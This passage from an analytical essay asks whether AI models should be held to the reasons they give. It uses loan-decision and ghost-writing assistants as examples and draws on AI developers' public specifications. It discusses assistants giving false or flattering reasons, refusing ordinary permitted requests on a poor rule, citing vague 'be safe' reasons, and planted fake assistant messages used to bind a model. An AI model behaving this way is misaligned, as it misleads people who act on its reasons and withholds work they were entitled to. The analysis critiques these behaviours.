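| Karvonen and colleagues | correct yes-or-no answers about edits | nothing, in the main version | new conversations and planted hints |
| Guo and colleagues | correct accounts of a cue's effect | ordinary behaviour | changes in the model's behaviour on the same task |

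The largest gains came on narrow tests and are a poor guide to how a method will perform elsewhere. Hase and Potts got a much smaller gain on ordinary related questions than on planted cues, and training in one setting didn't help in the other. Training on CHIVE's data generalised best, probably because real conversations contain many different causes. A bank that trained its assistant only to recognise the effect of the debt ratio shouldn't assume that its explanations about credit history had also improved.

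Explanation training is easier to add to a finished system, since it can leave decisions nearly unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Its ordinary responses changed about as much as they would if the model were compressed to save memory, and the penalty did not improve its predictions of the effects of edits. A bank could use this approach after it had tested and approved the assistant's lending decisions, then rerun a sample of files to confirm that the decisions hadn't changed.

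Behaviour training requires someone to approve the rule first. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to follow its explanation when the explanation describes its behaviour inaccurately but sets the right standard. The rule about consent could be such a standard, but only if the company has decided what counts as consent. Otherwise, the training might teach the assistant to write the letter for anyone who types "she agreed".

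## Whether a model should be held to its reasons

Training can bring a model's reasons and decisions closer together, but that doesn't settle whether developers ought to use it. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. People act on the reasons that AI systems give for their decisions.
2. When a reason doesn't match how the system decides, it misleads some of these people, and they lose time, money or a chance to object.
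3. Training can reduce the mismatch at a reasonable cost.
4. Developers should take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from misleading people who act on what they are told.
5. Developers should therefore train their models so that reasons and decisions match.

The third premise is the least secure, because whether it holds depends on the kind of explanation. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained became better at answering yes-or-no questions about changed cases, but the models' open-ended explanations made strong predictors less accurate. A company that trained only for open-ended explanations might leave its users worse off.

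The conclusion also requires less than it seems to. A company can satisfy it by changing only what the model says, but holding a model to its reasons would mean changing its decisions.

Honesty supports holding a model to its stated reasons even when nobody acts on them. A lending assistant that cites a debt ratio it ignored has made a false statement about its decision, whether or not the applicant pays off any debt. But honesty doesn't determine whether the assistant should change its reason or its decision, since either would make the statement true.

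One argument for holding a model to its reasons from one request to the next is that its behaviour is then easier to predict, although a model can also follow a bad rule predictably. OpenAI (2025) gives a similar justification for including default instructions in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A model could in theory work out what to do from general principles each time, but people would find its behaviour harder to predict.

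People also need reliable reasons in order to contest a decision. Suppose an applicant proves that the bank recorded their debt ratio wrongly. The assistant declines again, now citing their short time in the job. The applicant proves that this is wrong too, and the assistant cites their income. Even if the assistant always has a genuine reason to refuse, most applicants will give up when the lender reveals its reasons one at a time.

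### Spreading a bad reason

Making a model follow its reasons can turn an occasional mistake into a general one. Suppose 1,000 teachers ask a chat assistant for a letter in the voice of a historical figure. It refuses 50 of them, explaining that it doesn't write as real people. That reason is poor, since a classroom letter from Napoleon deceives nobody. Training the assistant to follow it consistently would produce 1,000 mistaken refusals instead of 50.

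Explanation training avoids this because it would lead the assistant to say that it usually writes such letters but sometimes declines. The company might then notice the fault and fix it. *Self-CTRL* similarly argues that explanations grounded in a model's behaviour can reveal worrying patterns for developers to correct.

Behaviour training has the advantage that a consistent error is easier to find, since a single teacher's complaint would describe the whole problem. But until somebody dealt with the complaint, 950 teachers who used to get their letters would go without. The argument for enforcement therefore also has to assume that someone has reviewed the reasons first.

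### Encouraging false claims

If the assistant reliably writes the letter once a user says that the named person has consented, some users will lie about consent. They would gain less by lying if the assistant sometimes ignored such claims.

Whether it should accept the claims depends on how many are true and on what is at stake. If a share *q* of the claims are true, an honest user gains *b* from the letter and a dishonest user does harm *h* with it, then accepting every claim does more good than harm when

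*q × b > (1 − q) × h.*

If half the claims are true, the benefit of believing a true one only has to be larger than the harm of believing a false one. If a fifth are true, it has to be more than four times as large. The assistant can probably take a user's word about a birthday speech in a friend's voice, but not about a letter to a bank in a customer's voice.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that is best overall. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

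Enforcement may help with false claims, because the developer must then decide in advance which claims the assistant will accept. If the assistant won't accept an unsupported claim of consent, it can say "I can't check whether she has consented", and a dishonest user can't get around that by adding a sentence that says she has.

### Vague reasons

A model can also stay consistent with its stated reasons by giving reasons vague enough to fit any decision. *Self-CTRL* reports that models trained without safeguards often came to cite the principle "be safe" in every situation. That reason may have been true, given the model's own understanding of safety, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which requests the model would refuse.

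The researchers partly addressed this by making the model state what it would write as well as what it wouldn't. A tester can check a single reason in much the same way, by looking for a similar request that the reason implies the model would accept. "I can't write as her without her consent" passes because it implies the model would accept the request if she consented. "I try to be safe" fails because it doesn't indicate which similar requests the model would accept.

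People who expect to answer for their reasons are also tempted to keep them vague. A bank that had to honour everything its assistant told applicants might instruct it to say only that they didn't meet the bank's standards. American credit law already treats that explanation as too vague. Any rule that made AI systems keep to their reasons would need to require a similar minimum of detail, because otherwise the lenders that said least would benefit most.

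### Reasons shaped to please the reader

A training method needs a way to score explanations, and readers' approval is easy to collect. Suppose a lending assistant declines an application partly because of the applicant's neighbourhood. Most applicants would find "your debt ratio is too high" more acceptable than the truth. If the bank rewards explanations that applicants rate as satisfactory, the assistant will learn to cite the debt ratio.

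Rewarding explanations that make readers confident would be no better, since Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy.

The remedy is to reward an explanation only when it leads to correct predictions of the model's later decisions. This removes the direct incentive to flatter, though the model might still learn wording that works for one particular reader. The *Self-CTRL* results are somewhat reassuring on that point, because rules scored by copies of the model under training also helped Gemini, another company's model. Nobody tested the rules on people, so a bank should run such a test before sending applicants explanations of this kind.

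### Leaving room for judgment

Perhaps the most serious worry is that a model held to its reasons will ignore something important that it didn't foresee. Suppose the assistant has told a user that it will write in a friend's voice if the friend consents. She consents, but the user then asks for a letter of resignation to her employer, when she may only have agreed to a birthday speech. An assistant that wrote the letter because "she has consented" would be keeping to its stated reason without considering whether her consent covered the letter.

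Under a presumptive commitment, the assistant can stop and explain that a resignation letter needs more specific permission, as long as it names the new factor and treats other resignation letters the same way. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a similar example from the latest version of OpenAI's Spec, in which an AI agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The user can still rely on the agent to pay ordinary bills, and they learn from the agent's question why this one is different.

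That answer works only for factors that a model can put into words. An experienced fraud examiner may sense that something is wrong with an application, and be right more often than not, without being able to say why. *Self-CTRL* acknowledges that its training could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to describe. It found little sign of harm, since scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two percentage points, but such a test is a poor measure of judgment in difficult cases.

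Holding a model to its reasons matters more for some decisions than for others. A lender shouldn't refuse a loan on a hunch, because the applicant would have nothing to dispute, but it could use the hunch to send the file to a person for closer inspection. A chat assistant has more freedom, since if it declines to write a letter, the user can usually write one or look elsewhere.

### Weaker standards

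Developers can protect people from misleading reasons without requiring a model's later decisions to follow every reason it gives. The table lists five alternatives, each with a message the loan applicant might receive.

| Standard | What the applicant might be told | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the reason or openly withdraw it | "We were wrong to cite your debt ratio. The problem is your time in the job." | the applicant may already have paid off the debt |
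| State which conditions would be enough | "We would approve you today at 35%, with the same income and job." | hard to do for open-ended requests |
| Mark the reason as partial | "Your debt ratio counted against you, but other things did too." | doesn't identify the other things |
| Decline without giving a reason | "We can't offer you a loan." | leaves nothing to correct or contest |
| Let fixed rules decide and the model explain | "You needed a score of 0, and yours was −1.0." | ignores whatever the rules leave out |

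American courts hold government agencies to something like the first standard. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court would not uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency hadn't relied on when it made the order. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result for a different reason, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. The first ruling entitled the people affected to a fresh decision on stated grounds, but it didn't guarantee them a better outcome.

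A language model faces no penalty for withdrawing a reason, however, so the company has to count how often this happens. If 30 of every 100 applicants who return after fixing the cited problem are told that the reason has changed, the bank's reasons are bad, even if it withdraws them openly. The company also has to store the reasons, because the model may lose access to what it said even within one conversation. ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and OpenAI warns that users may not know which parts the model can still access.

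Stating sufficient conditions is much more useful to the loan applicant, and the bank can test the claim before sending the message by resubmitting the file with those conditions met. This approach suits the letter less well, because consent might be enough for a birthday speech but not for a resignation, and the assistant can't list every kind of letter in advance. It could still state the condition for the current request, such as "I'll write this speech if she has agreed to it."

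A warning that a reason is partial is useful when it is specific to the case. If the bank's tests show that the assistant would decline the application even at a ratio of 35%, the applicant should know that before selling a car. But if the assistant attaches the same warning to every refusal, people will learn to skip it.

Declining without a reason at least avoids giving a false one. It makes sense for some dangerous requests, where an explanation might show the user how to reword the request to get through. It works badly when the refusal may rest on a misunderstanding, because a user who already has consent won't know to mention it. American lenders can't withhold their reasons when they deny credit, because they must disclose the principal ones.

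The last standard gives the strongest protection for consequential decisions. If the bank uses the loan formula to decide and the language model only to explain the result, ordinary software can check the explanation. If the model tells an applicant that a ratio of 40% would have been enough, the software can recalculate the score, find that it would still be −0.5, and block the message. However, the formula can't consider a letter explaining that the debt came from a single hospital bill, so a bank could let staff review such letters.

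Nobody can write a formula for deciding which letters to write in other people's voices. Instead, the chat assistant should probably state a condition only when it will act on it, openly withdraw any reason it can no longer defend, and otherwise decline without inventing a reason.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The firm limits are there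 to protect people.

OpenAI still leans towards rules more than Anthropic does. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the gap may have widened. In March 2026, OpenAI defended its chain of command, which ranks instructions from the company, developers and users. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone. The new Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

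Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms. Its constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. People who want to hold a model to its stated reasons claim much the same advantages for doing so.

Both companies want their models to be truthful about themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. More specifically, Cornelißen reports that the model should answer fully and accurately when asked how it used context such as memories and past conversations. If ChatGPT refused to write a letter because of something the user wrote last month, it should say so when the user asks whether that made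 a difference. Anthropic's constitution applies the principle to reasoning in general. Claude may explore ideas before it answers, but its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

Neither demand amounts to a right to an explanation for every refusal. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI committed to being transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Spec itself. Mowshowitz found that the group of principles containing this commitment had not changed in 2026. A ChatGPT user can therefore look up OpenAI's general rules, but can't infer from the commitment that every refusal will come with a reason. The commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI only encourages other developers to follow it, so a bank that built its lending assistant on an OpenAI model wouldn't be bound by it.

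The constitution is more explicit about refusals. Claude should make it clear when it is declining, rather than quietly give a worse answer while pretending to do its best. It doesn't always have to explain why, but it shouldn't give a false reason. Even when a business has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere.

Neither company treats a reason given once as a rule for later cases. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model's own earlier messages have no authority, like quoted text, and the model should not let them affect how it interprets higher-level principles. Mowshowitz describes the chain of command as fundamentally unchanged. So if ChatGPT tells a user it would write the letter with consent, the remark doesn't oblige it to write the letter when the user replies.

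A model's past reasons should not bind it just because they appear in the conversation. The problem is practical, since developers can insert messages that look like the model's own but that it never generated. If past reasons had authority, someone could plant a sentence such as "I always help once the user confirms consent" and then hold the model to it. A reason meant to bind the model needs to come from a record the company controls.

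Anthropic comes a little closer to Schauer's view that a reason covers similar cases. Because many people send Claude similar messages, the constitution describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like policies than individual choices. It also lists keeping commitments among the widely shared values that Claude should respect. That would cover an explicit promise, such as "tell me that she agreed and I'll write it", but the constitution doesn't say that giving a reason creates a commitment.
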